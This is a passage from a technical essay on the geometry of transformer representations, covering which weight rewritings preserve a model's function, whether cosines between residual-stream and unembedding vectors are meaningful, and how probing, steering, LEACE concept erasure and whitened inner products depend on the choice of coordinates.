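3. Replace every matrix W that writes to the stream with RW, and any bias b it adds with Rb. If the layer used to add z to x, the stream is now Rx + Rz = R(x + z).
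4. Replace every unembedding vector u with Ru.

The next weight matrix can undo an invertible map A applied before RMSNorm only if A is a rotation or reflection times a number. This requires a matrix B such that RMSNorm(Ax) = B · RMSNorm(x) for every x. The left side is a multiple of Ax and the right side is a multiple of Bx, so A and B must send each vector to the same line. In two or more dimensions, this is possible only if B is a multiple of A. The ratio ‖Ax‖/‖x‖ must then be the same for every x, which is true only of rotations and reflections times a number.

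Doubling the first entry, for instance, turns (3, 4) and (4, 3), which both have length 5, into (6, 4) and (8, 3), with lengths of about 7.2 and 8.5. If the next matrix halves the first entry, the layer receives the correct vector scaled by 0.69 in the first case and 0.59 in the second. This scaling error depends on the vector, so no single matrix can correct it for every x.

Each layer adds its output directly to the stream, so R must be the same throughout the network. Ashkboos and colleagues compress models by rotating each layer's vectors onto their principal components and deleting the smallest components. This requires a different rotation at each layer, so they had to insert an extra matrix into the path that carries the stream past each layer, which changes the architecture. Without such matrices, the architecture also fixes the angles between vectors from different layers.

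Gains that differ between coordinates generally don't commute with a rotation. But each set of gains comes just before a weight matrix, so we can multiply the gains into that matrix and set them to 1. *QuaRot* (2024) does this before rotating. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) shows that if the gains stay where they are, R can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, as long as no two coordinates have equal gains in every normalization step. Sweeney checked five public models and found no such pair. Reordering and sign flips preserve all angles, as rotations do, so the difference between these results matters only for claims about individual coordinates.

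### Centring, scale and tied embeddings

GPT-2 and some other models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry before rescaling the vector. Every layer is therefore unaffected by the component of the stream along (1, 1, …, 1), so we can change this component freely. For example, the input embeddings (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) are perpendicular. Adding 5 to every entry of every input embedding turns them into (6, 4, 5) and (6, 6, 3), whose cosine is 0.95, but every layer still receives the same input after LayerNorm.

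In a LayerNorm model, the architecture fixes angles only between vectors whose averages have been subtracted. Ashkboos and colleagues build the subtraction into the embeddings and the matrices that write to the stream, which turns the model into an RMSNorm model and allows any rotation. In the original coordinates, even flipping the sign of one coordinate is not allowed, because it changes the average. When Sweeney flipped signs at random in GPT-2, the logits changed by as much as 106, compared with at most 0.00013 for permitted rewritings of seven other models.

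Both kinds of normalization discard the overall scale of the residual stream. We can therefore multiply the input embeddings and everything the layers write by the same positive number without changing the output, except for the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. This leaves lengths in the stream defined only up to one factor, which all layers share because the stream is a running sum.

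Some models are tied: they use the same vector for a token's input embedding and its unembedding. A rotation changes both in the same way, so it is compatible with tying if the gains before the unembedding are all equal. If the gains differ, folding them into the unembedding vectors makes those vectors differ from the input embeddings, and the model is no longer tied. If the model stays tied and keeps its unequal final gains, the only changes possible are reordering coordinates, flipping signs and changing the overall scale.

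### After the final norm

The last RMSNorm produces a normalized vector n and multiplies each entry by its gain to give the final hidden state h. Entry i contributes gᵢnᵢuᵢ to a token's logit, where gᵢ is the gain and uᵢ is the i-th entry of the token's unembedding vector. In an untied model, we can double gᵢ and halve the i-th entry of every unembedding vector without changing any logit.

| Gains | First difference | Second difference | Angle |
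|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 53° |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 90° |
| (4, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, −1) | 127° |

The three models always give the same probabilities. For example, when n is (1, 1), the two log-odds are 3 and 1 in all three. A researcher who computed the cosine from the second model's stored vectors would conclude that the concepts are unrelated, but folding in the gains first would give an angle of 53 degrees.

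Changing the gains can't affect the right angle between gender and royalty in the original toy model, because those two directions lie along the axes. But if we first rotate the stream by 45 degrees, the gender step becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the royalty step becomes (−0.71, 0.71). Raising the first gain from 1 to 2.41 then divides the first entries by 2.41. The resulting steps, (0.29, 0.71) and (−0.29, 0.71), are 45 degrees apart.

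The same method can produce any inner product on the unembedding differences, because every positive definite matrix has the form RᵀDR, where R is a rotation and D is diagonal with positive diagonal entries. At this reading point, an untied transformer with learned gains can have any angles that its output probabilities allow.

Folding in the gains removes this freedom, even for models trained separately. Suppose two such models have the same number of dimensions and no output bias, give the same probabilities and satisfy the diversity condition. By Roeder and colleagues' theorem, their normalized vectors are related by n′ = An. Both sets of vectors have length √d, so ‖An‖ = ‖n‖ in every context. If the vectors n point in enough different directions, A must be a rotation or reflection. (In two dimensions, three directions are enough, counting opposite directions as one.) The probabilities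 then determine the angles between the folded unembedding differences, but only because we know both models end in RMSNorm.

There is no equally strong argument for earlier layers. Sweeney's theorem covers rewritings that carry a change of coordinates through the weights and normalization steps, but he points out that it doesn't cover every model with the same outputs. The table lists the rewritings derived so far.

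| Vectors | Rewritings that preserve the function | Are Euclidean cosines fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys without RoPE | Any invertible map per head | No |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | Rotation and scaling of each pair of entries | No |
| Values | Any invertible map per head | No |
| ReLU neurons | Reordering and positive scaling | No |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotations, reflections and one overall scale | Yes |
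| Residual stream with LayerNorm | The same, plus changes along (1, 1, …, 1) | Only after centring |
| Stored unembedding differences, untied | Rotations, then a change of gains | No |
| Stored unembedding differences, tied, with unequal final gains | Reordering, sign flips and one overall scale | Yes |
| Unembedding differences with gains folded in | Rotations and reflections | Yes |

### What training adds

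Weight decay can favour some of the rewritings that the architecture allows over others. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, which rotations don't change but stretching usually does. If we multiply a query matrix by c and divide its key matrix by c, the penalty is c²‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²/c², where ‖W‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The penalty is lowest when this sum is the same for both rescaled matrices. Godfrey and colleagues list this loss of scaling freedom among the effects their theory omits.

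Random initialization also favours Euclidean length. Developers commonly draw the entries of a weight matrix independently from one bell-shaped distribution. Rotating the matrix leaves that distribution unchanged, but stretching one axis changes it.

The updates made by the optimizer, the algorithm that changes the weights, also depend on a model's coordinates. Kim gives an example with two weights, a and b, that affect the output only through their product. The starting points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a product of 1. If training pushes the product towards zero, one step of Adam with a step size of 0.01 lowers every weight by 0.01, so the products become 0.980 and 0.899. Kim proves that no standard optimizer keeps two such models equivalent if both use the same learning rate.

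Kim also rescaled pairs of matrices in a partly trained language model with 124 million parameters. The rescaling barely changed the model's validation loss, but after further training its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 higher than an unmodified copy's. Periodically rebalancing the paired matrices during that training reduced the gap to less than 0.02.

Unlike ordinary gradient descent, Adam treats rotated versions of a model differently. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam performs worse under certain random rotations of the weights. Caples relayed this sensitivity to rotation as the explanation for a transformer's unusual dimensions. Those dimensions are evidence of a privileged basis, meaning that the coordinate axes behave differently from random directions.

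Elhage and colleagues examined a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these dimensions exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point in the test data. They also measured kurtosis, which is about 3 for numbers drawn from a normal distribution and higher when a few of them are extreme. The kurtosis of a stream vector's entries was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

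Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. Replacing LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates didn't remove the extreme values. Rotating the trained model's weights barely affected its loss, which counts against the idea that the model needs these axes because of floating-point rounding. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and every layer, so that the layers and the stream used different coordinates. The extreme values appeared in the layers' coordinates but not in the stream's. When every read and write had its own rotation, the extreme values almost vanished. Both rotated models performed as well as the original. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the extreme values to the Adam optimizer, the strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes.

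Later work changed the optimizer. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, which computes Adam's running averages in rotated coordinates, and reported that this sharply lowers kurtosis and effectively eliminates the extreme values. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) also found lower kurtosis with rotated versions of Adam and a related optimizer. These experiments considerably strengthen the evidence that Adam causes the extreme values.

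A privileged coordinate may still be specific to one training history. Sweeney found that models fine-tuned from the same base model kept 96% to 100% of their coordinates in place. Only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had a stable match between models from separate pretraining runs.

### Why a fixed angle may not be meaningful

The architecture fixes angles in the residual stream because RMSNorm uses Euclidean length, but developers could have chosen another formula. For any invertible A, we can build a network whose stream contains Ax instead of x, and which normalizes a vector v by dividing it by √(vᵀNv/d), with N = A⁻ᵀA⁻¹. Since (Ax)ᵀN(Ax) = ‖x‖², the divisor is the same as in the original network, and the weight matrices can absorb A everywhere else. The new network computes the same function, but its architecture fixes angles under N, and its Euclidean angles can be quite different from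 the original's.

RMSNorm gives Euclidean angles some role in the computation. If a layer adds v to x, the squared length becomes ‖x‖² + 2x·v + ‖v‖², so the angle between x and v affects how much the next normalization shrinks x. Adding (4, −3) to (3, 4), at a right angle, reduces the contribution of (3, 4) to the normalized vector by 29%. Adding another (3, 4) leaves the normalized vector unchanged. The angle affects the strength of a signal, but a small angle doesn't imply that two vectors represent similar concepts. Attention compares two positions using W_Q and W_K instead of the plain dot product of their stream vectors.

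Extreme coordinates can also produce large cosines that have little to do with meaning. Suppose two vectors share one entry of 20, and their other 100 entries are all 1 or −1 and agree half the time. Their cosine is 0.8, but without the shared entry it would be 0. Even if Adam produced the large entry, the architecture would still fix the cosine at 0.8. The kurtosis experiments can't show how often this happens, because rotating a set of vectors spreads an extreme entry over many coordinates and lowers the kurtosis without changing any cosine.

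An angle that is fixed within one network may differ in another trained for the same task. Godfrey and colleagues compared 32 pairs of small image classifiers trained from different random seeds. They used a similarity score that is 1 when a rotation or reflection maps one network's activations exactly onto the other's. The score averaged 0.77 at the third layer and 0.51 at the tenth. These networks are not transformers, so the figures may not carry over to language models.

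## Where do probes and steering vectors depend on Euclidean length?

A linear probe gives the same readings in every rewriting of a model if its weights change by the rule for functionals, w → A⁻ᵀw. In practice, researchers fit a new probe to the rewritten model instead of converting an old one. The new probe matches the old one only if the fitting procedure doesn't use Euclidean length, and most common procedures do.

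### Fitting a probe

Linear regression chooses the weights w that minimize the squared error between w·h and a label z. If the hidden states and labels average zero, the solution is w = Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states and c contains the covariance of each entry of h with z. Rewriting the model with A turns Σ into AΣAᵀ and c into Ac, so the new solution is (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Ac = A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹c = A⁻ᵀw, as required.

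Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the squared Euclidean length of w, which keeps the weights small when data are scarce. Its solution is (Σ + λI)⁻¹c, and the identity matrix I doesn't change when the coordinates do. Suppose the covariance matrix Σ is the identity, c is (1, 1) and λ is 1, so the weights are (0.5, 0.5). If we multiply the first entry of every hidden state by 10 and refit, Σ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, c is (10, 1), and the weights are about (0.099, 0.5). The new first weight is equivalent to a weight of 0.99 on the original entry, compared with 0.5 before the rescaling.

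| Penalty λ | Weights fitted in the original coordinates | Weights fitted after rescaling, read in the original coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.99, 0.5) |

On the hidden state (1, −1), the first penalised probe gives 0 and the second gives 0.49. The penalty halves the first weight in the original coordinates but barely shrinks it after the rescaling, because the rescaled entry has large values, so its weight can be small and incur little penalty.

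Ridge regression after a rewriting A is the same as regression in the old coordinates with the penalty λwᵀA⁻¹A⁻ᵀw. Choosing an L2 penalty, which penalises squared length, therefore means choosing an inner product on functionals. Yao and colleagues point out that the standard penalty gives equivalent fits only under isometries. One covariant alternative is to penalise wᵀΣw, the variance of the probe's outputs, but this only divides every weight by 1 + λ, without changing the probe's direction.

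Researchers often standardise the hidden states first, to give each entry mean zero and variance one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this before using logistic regression with an L2 penalty of 10 to fit probes that predict the probability of a label. Standardising would undo the factor of 10 in the example, but it makes the fit depend on the coordinate axes. Suppose the two entries are uncorrelated with variances 9 and 1, c is (3, 1) and λ is 1. Standardised ridge regression then gives weights of (0.17, 0.5). If we rotate the hidden states by 45 degrees first, both entries have variance 5, and the same procedure gives weights equivalent to (0.21, 0.17) in the old coordinates. Rotations are among the rewritings that RMSNorm allows in the residual stream, so a penalised probe on standardised hidden states can differ between two versions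 of the same network. Using an L2 penalty without standardising avoids this problem.

Dropping the penalty doesn't always remove the dependence on length. With fewer examples than dimensions, at least one linear boundary, and usually infinitely many, will almost always separate the two classes perfectly. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression then converges to the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest in Euclidean distance from the nearest examples. With one positive example at (1, 1) and one negative example at (−1, −1), the probe direction is (1, 1). If we multiply the first entry of each example by 10, the same procedure gives (10, 1), which is (100, 1) in the old coordinates.

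### When a penalty decides the cosines

The form of a penalty can also determine the geometry of the vectors that a model learns. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies this in linear recommender systems, which learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's choices from their dot products. Engineers often compare the items by cosine similarity. As with logits, the predictions stay the same if we stretch one axis for the users and shrink it by the same factor for the items.

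Steck and colleagues compared two common ways of penalising such a model. One penalises the squared entries of the product of the two learned matrices. Stretching doesn't change this product, which determines the predictions, so the training objective has the same value and the predictions are the same for every stretched version. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted stretching makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero.

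The other penalises the squared entries of the user vectors and the item vectors separately. Stretching the vectors changes this penalty, so the solution can vary only by rotation, which leaves the cosines unchanged. The penalty fixes the scaling by making the two sets of vectors equally large along each principal direction of the data. This rule doesn't take similarity of meaning into account, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether it gives the best similarities in practice. A language model's prediction loss resembles the first case, and weight decay resembles the second.

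Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters. Stretching a single solution in three ways gave three different patterns of item similarity, and the model with the separate penalty gave another. They compared the patterns by eye, and their theory covers only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because different layers may be regularized in different ways, but didn't test any.

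*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from the missing normalization and that the freedom disappears when every embedding has length 1. This is right if the model computes its predictions from the unit vectors, for the same reason that RMSNorm rules out stretching the residual stream. But rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training on ordinary dot products doesn't help, because cosine similarity already includes that rescaling.

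### From probe weights to a displacement

Researchers usually steer with a probe by adding its weights to the hidden state. The gender probe is (1, 0) in both toy models. Before any steering, both models give a royal token a probability of 0.881 after "Long live the". Researchers can instead steer with a difference-in-means vector, which is the average hidden state for one class minus the average for the other. If two male contexts in the first toy model have hidden states (0, 1) and (0, 3), and two female contexts have (1, 1) and (1, 3), the difference in means (female minus male) is (1, 0). In the second toy model, the same four contexts give (1, −1).

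| What the researcher adds | Royal probability, first model | Royal probability, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 0.881 | 0.953 |
| Difference in means | 0.881 | 0.881 |

All four interventions raise the probability of a female token from 0.731 to 0.881. The difference in means also has the same effect on royalty in both models, because it is by definition a displacement.

This consistency doesn't guarantee that adding the vector changes only gender. If the female contexts had hidden states (1, 2) and (1, 4), the difference in means would be (1, 1) in the first model, and adding it would raise the royal probability to 0.953 in both models. The vector would reflect the researcher's choice of contexts, including its bias towards royalty, in every coordinate system.

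Park and colleagues show that adding probe weights to a hidden state moves it the smallest Euclidean distance that produces a chosen probe reading. In the second toy model, the displacements (1, 0) and (1, −1) raise the log-odds of woman over man equally, but (1, 0) is shorter, with length 1 instead of 1.41. Under a different distance, a different displacement would be shortest. Park and colleagues' own method uses a distance computed from the output distribution.

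The opposite mistake is to use a displacement as a probe. Marks and Tegmark call the difference in means, θ, a mass-mean direction, and one of their probes scores a hidden state h by θ·h. For test data from the same distribution as the training data, they use Σ⁻¹θ instead, where Σ is now the covariance within each class. Under a rewriting, θ becomes Aθ and Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, so Σ⁻¹θ becomes A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹θ, which is how a functional transforms. This corrected probe is linear discriminant analysis. Multiplying its weights by Σ recovers the difference in means, so the covariance matrix converts between the two kinds of vector in any coordinates, though the result depends on which texts the researcher samples.

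### Comparing directions for steering

Marks and Tegmark tested logistic-regression and difference-in-means directions on two LLaMA-2 models. They fitted probes to true and false statements about cities, then added the probes' directions to the models' hidden states for statements about Spanish–English translations. They scored each intervention from 0, for no effect, to 1, if the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it labeled true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference in means 0.77. In the reverse experiment, making true statements look false, they scored 0.19 and 0.90. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, at 0.55 and 0.58 in the first experiment and 0.99 and 0.89 in the reverse. The two kinds of probe classified the translation statements about equally well, so accuracy did not predict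 how well a direction would steer.

Part of the gap may come from how the experiment scaled each vector. Marks and Tegmark chose the scale so that adding the vector would change the probe's output from its value for the average false statement to its value for the average true one. For a logistic probe, the scaled vector is the orthogonal projection of the difference in means onto the line of the probe's weights. Its length is therefore the length of the difference in means multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two. If that cosine were 0.5, the logistic vector would move the hidden state half as far as the difference in means would.

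The cosine is sometimes close to 1. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports averages of 0.99 and 0.98 for compassion in two models, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty. A large ridge penalty can also produce a high cosine, because as λ grows, the ridge solution (Σ + λI)⁻¹c approaches a multiple of c, which for two classes is parallel to the difference in means.

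Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used this to build a continuous family of directions, (Σ + λI)⁻¹θ, which runs from the covariance-corrected probe at small λ to the difference in means at large λ. They tested it on instruction-tuned LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared all directions at the same level of side effects, measured as the average KL divergence that steering caused on unrelated sentences, so that no direction would look better just because it was applied more strongly.

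The best probe was not the best steering direction for truthfulness or sentiment in any of the three models, and steering worked better with directions closer to the difference in means. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The transformation rules would suggest this, since the difference in means, at one end of the family, is a proper displacement, while the other end is a proper functional. But the rules don't predict how well either will work, and for sentiment an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference in means. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

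The position of an intermediate direction depends on Euclidean length because λ multiplies the identity matrix. The average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so a λ of 10 would be much larger than the covariance in LLaMA but would hardly affect it in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of this average variance, which corrects for overall scale but not for the stretching of individual directions.

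Sadeghi and Becker also moved directions between models of different widths. Using text unrelated to the concepts, they fitted a linear map A from the source model's hidden states to the target model's, and another in the reverse direction. They mapped displacements with A and probes with the transpose of the reverse map, which equals A⁻ᵀ when the two maps are inverses. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance. The transferred difference in means kept less of its steering effect in 11 of 12 comparisons between models, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance.

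### How far to push

The strength of steering also needs a unit, and researchers use several:

- The raw difference in means times a coefficient. Activation Addition, an early steering method, leaves its vectors unnormalised.
- A vector rescaled to a standard length. Contrastive Activation Addition equalises lengths across behaviours but not across layers, as Yao and colleagues note. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) rescales each vector to the length of the layer's average activation.
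- A unit vector times a fraction of the hidden state's own length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tries fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.
- A unit vector times the standard deviation of the activations along it, as in Inference-Time Intervention, a method for making answers more truthful.

The case for rescaling is that residual stream vectors tend to get longer in later layers, and their typical length differs between models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) argues that raw coefficients invalidate comparisons between models, because the size of the push depends unpredictably on the model and on the length of the steering vector.

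Rescaling has its own drawback, because it makes the strength of steering differ between the toy models. Suppose we steer towards "female" in each model with the correct displacement, rescaled to half the hidden state's length. In the first model, the hidden state (1, 2) has length 2.24, and steering multiplies the odds of woman over man by 3.06. In the second, the hidden state (1, 1) has length 1.41, and steering multiplies the odds by 1.65. Adding the raw difference in means with a coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.72 in both models.

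Rotations and changes of overall scale don't change a steering vector's length as a fraction of the hidden state's length, so this fraction is consistent across the rewritings that RMSNorm allows in the residual stream. But it might not be a good unit for comparing two different networks, because a single extreme coordinate can greatly increase the hidden state's length. For example, a vector with 100 entries of 1 or −1 has length 10, and adding one entry of 20 raises its length to 22.4. A steering vector set to 10% of the hidden state's length would then grow from 1 to 2.24.

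*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that the lengths of hidden states varied much more between prompts in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen models. Probes given only the length did little better than chance at recognising concepts. The paper also found that two steering methods that preserve length behaved differently, so keeping the length fixed doesn't by itself explain why some steering is more stable.

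Sadeghi and Becker use a different kind of unit, a fixed side effect on the model's predictions. They push the hidden state by a fraction of its length, choosing the fraction for each direction so that every push has the same side effect. Multiplying all hidden states by a constant, or changing the steering vector's length, therefore doesn't change the comparison between directions.

### Removing a concept

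A researcher can also remove a concept from the hidden states, usually by orthogonal projection, which subtracts h's component along a direction v and leaves the part at right angles to v. Unlike adding a vector, projection requires an inner product. Yao and colleagues note that a prominent study of refusal used one difference-in-means vector in both ways, adding it at its natural length to induce refusal and projecting it out to suppress refusal.

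Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. For a concept with two classes, a linear map P applied to centred hidden states makes these averages equal exactly when it sends the difference in means to zero. Many maps do this, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the hidden states least in mean square.

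For two classes, with v the difference in means, Σ the covariance matrix of all the hidden states and w = Σ⁻¹v, the method is

h → h − [(w·h)/(w·v)] v.

LEACE measures the concept with the functional w and subtracts a displacement along v. Orthogonal projection uses the same formula with v in place of w, so v serves as both the functional and the displacement. LEACE is generally an oblique projection, because it moves h along v onto the plane where w·h is zero, and that plane usually isn't perpendicular to v.

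Suppose v is (1, 0) and the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Then w is (1, −1). Orthogonal projection turns (h₁, h₂) into (0, h₂), with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE turns it into (h₂, h₂), with a mean squared change of 1. LEACE can keep the part of h₁ that is linearly predictable from h₂ because h₂ is uncorrelated with the concept.

If we instead write the hidden states as (h₁ − h₂, h₂), the difference in means is still (1, 0), but the covariance matrix becomes the identity. Orthogonal projection now sets the first entry to zero, which in the old coordinates gives (h₂, h₂), the same result as LEACE. The result of orthogonal projection therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, unlike that of LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves more generally that LEACE reduces to orthogonal projection when the hidden states have zero mean and identity covariance.

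Belrose and colleagues prove that, of the maps that make a representation uncorrelated with a concept, one minimises the mean squared change under every inner product at once. In coordinates where the chosen inner product has a diagonal matrix, the mean squared change is a weighted sum of the mean squared changes in each coordinate. The requirement also applies to each coordinate separately, so we can minimise the terms one at a time, and the weights don't affect the answer.

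Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. They erased this information from the input to every layer and compared LEACE with SAL, an earlier method that ignores correlations between features.

| Model | No erasure | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
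| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

The numbers are prediction losses in bits per byte. A model that used only the overall frequency of each token would score 2.90 on the LLaMA text, so SAL made the LLaMA models' predictions worse than that. Belrose and colleagues conclude that they would have overestimated the importance of parts of speech if they had used only SAL. SAL also lacks LEACE's adjustment for the average hidden state, so the oblique projection may not account for the whole difference.

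### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a claim that sounds like the one about coordinates, but for a different reason. When the hidden state is displaced by a small vector v, the logits change by approximately Jv, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each entry of the hidden state. If J sends some vector n to zero, then v and v + n have approximately the same effect, so we can't tell from the outputs which of the two is the "real" direction for a concept.

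The experiments steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the middle layer for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Each steering vector was a difference in means over 50 pairs of prompts. The experiments then added random vectors at right angles to it, and separate classifiers scored the models' output. The change in scores was measured by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, and anything below 0.2 was treated as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, Cohen's d averaged about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

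They also compared the difference in means with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d stayed below 0.27. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because d compares one steered output with another, so it would also be small if neither vector had much effect.

Adding a random vector as long as the steering vector moved the logits 54–84% as far as the steering vector did in Llama, and 85–105% as far in Qwen. So these random vectors were not in the null space, the set of vectors that J sends to zero, even though most of their effect didn't show up in the classifiers' outputs.

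Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding the random vector moved the logits 27–53% less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. Replacing a vector with an unrelated one of equal length changes the activation by √2 times as much as adding the unrelated vector, so the reduction would be about 29% if the logits responded equally to every direction. In Qwen it was 27–33%. The reductions were larger in Llama partly because the replacement also removes the steering vector's effect.

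Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the null space also has problems. They counted the directions in which activations varied appreciably over 200 prompts, and found about 60 of 4,096 in Llama and 116–139 of 2,048 in Qwen. But activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, and a direction in which they rarely vary may still affect the logits if someone pushes activations along it. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the low-variance directions match the null space of J. In one test, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisier classifiers, but more noise would normally lower d, because the standard deviation is in its denominator. The experiments support a narrower claim, that many vectors shift a trait score by similar amounts. This still undermines the inference from successful steering to a unique concept direction.

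The two kinds of non-identifiability can occur separately. In the original toy model, the unembedding differences span the plane, so every nonzero displacement changes some log-odds in every context, and no two displacements have the same effect. The angles between vectors still depend on the coordinates. In the three-dimensional toy model, the third entry never affects the probabilities, so (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 7) are different interventions with the same effect in a single coordinate system. Rewriting that model gives both vectors new coordinates, but they remain two interventions. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat the rewriting freedom separately in an appendix and note that nobody can use it to steer a fixed model, because it requires changing the next layer's weights.

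## Does whitening the unembedding vectors give a meaningful inner product?

Converting a probe's weights into a displacement requires an inner product, and the output probabilities don't determine one. Park and colleagues propose choosing one based on what the vectors mean. They call two concepts causally separable if we can vary each while leaving the other unchanged. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The choice between English and French isn't causally separable from the choice between English and Russian, because changing a word to French and to Russian at once makes no sense.

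A causal inner product is one that makes the unembedding directions of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal. We therefore require the directions for gender and royalty to be orthogonal, instead of hoping to find that they are. We could collect directions for a great many concepts and solve for a suitable matrix M, but Park and colleagues consider this infeasible and use the vocabulary instead.

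### From separable concepts to a covariance matrix

Suppose a d-dimensional model has d concepts, any two of which are causally separable, and their directions form a basis. Let G be the matrix whose columns are these directions gᵢ, each scaled to length 1 under the unknown matrix M.

1. The directions are orthogonal and have length 1, so GᵀMG = I. This gives M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
2. The displacement Mgᵢ changes concept i and no other, because (Mgᵢ)·gⱼ = gᵢᵀMgⱼ = 0 whenever j differs from i.
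3. Pick a token y at random, with every token in the vocabulary equally likely. The number (Mgᵢ)·u(y) measures how strongly the token expresses concept i. Assume that these numbers are uncorrelated for separable concepts. If C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, then gᵢᵀMCMgⱼ = 0, so GᵀMCMG is a diagonal matrix. Call it D⁻¹.
4. By step 1, GᵀM = G⁻¹, so C = GD⁻¹Gᵀ. If D is the identity, C = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, and therefore M = C⁻¹.

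The inner product of two unembedding differences a and b is then aᵀC⁻¹b. Multiplying every unembedding vector by C^(−1/2), which is called whitening, gives vectors whose covariance matrix is the identity. The ordinary dot product of two differences between whitened vectors equals this inner product.

The derivation needs five assumptions:

- Each concept has a single direction, so the differences for all its word pairs are positive multiples of one vector.
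- Some inner product makes every causally separable pair orthogonal.
- There are d mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis. For LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, d is 4,096.
- The strengths of separable concepts are uncorrelated across a uniformly sampled vocabulary. Learning that a random word is French, for example, should tell us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.
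- D is the identity, so the vocabulary varies equally along every concept when each concept's direction has length 1.

Park and colleagues say they have no principle for the last choice, setting D to the identity. Orthogonality imposes d(d − 1)/2 constraints on a matrix with d(d + 1)/2 free entries, which leaves d degrees of freedom. In the first toy model, any diagonal matrix with positive entries makes gender and royalty orthogonal. Setting D to the identity selects 4 times the identity matrix, which puts the step from man to queen at 45 degrees to gender. The matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal also keeps gender and royalty orthogonal, but it makes that angle 27 degrees. So even if the first four assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees right angles between separable concepts, but other angles depend on the choice of D.

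### The same angles in every rewriting

Whitening does solve the problem of coordinates. Suppose we replace every unembedding vector u by A⁻ᵀu + s. The constant s has no effect on a covariance matrix, so the new matrix is C′ = A⁻ᵀCA⁻¹, with inverse AC⁻¹Aᵀ. The differences a and b become A⁻ᵀa and A⁻ᵀb, and s cancels from them too. Their new inner product is

(A⁻ᵀa)ᵀ(AC⁻¹Aᵀ)(A⁻ᵀb) = aᵀA⁻¹AC⁻¹AᵀA⁻ᵀb = aᵀC⁻¹b.

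The proof requires C to have an inverse, which it does exactly when the unembedding differences span the whole space.

In the second toy model, C⁻¹ has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying royalty, (1, 1), by C⁻¹ gives (0, 4). The dot product of (0, 4) with gender, (1, 0), is zero, so the angle between royalty and gender under the whitened inner product is 90 degrees, as in the first model.

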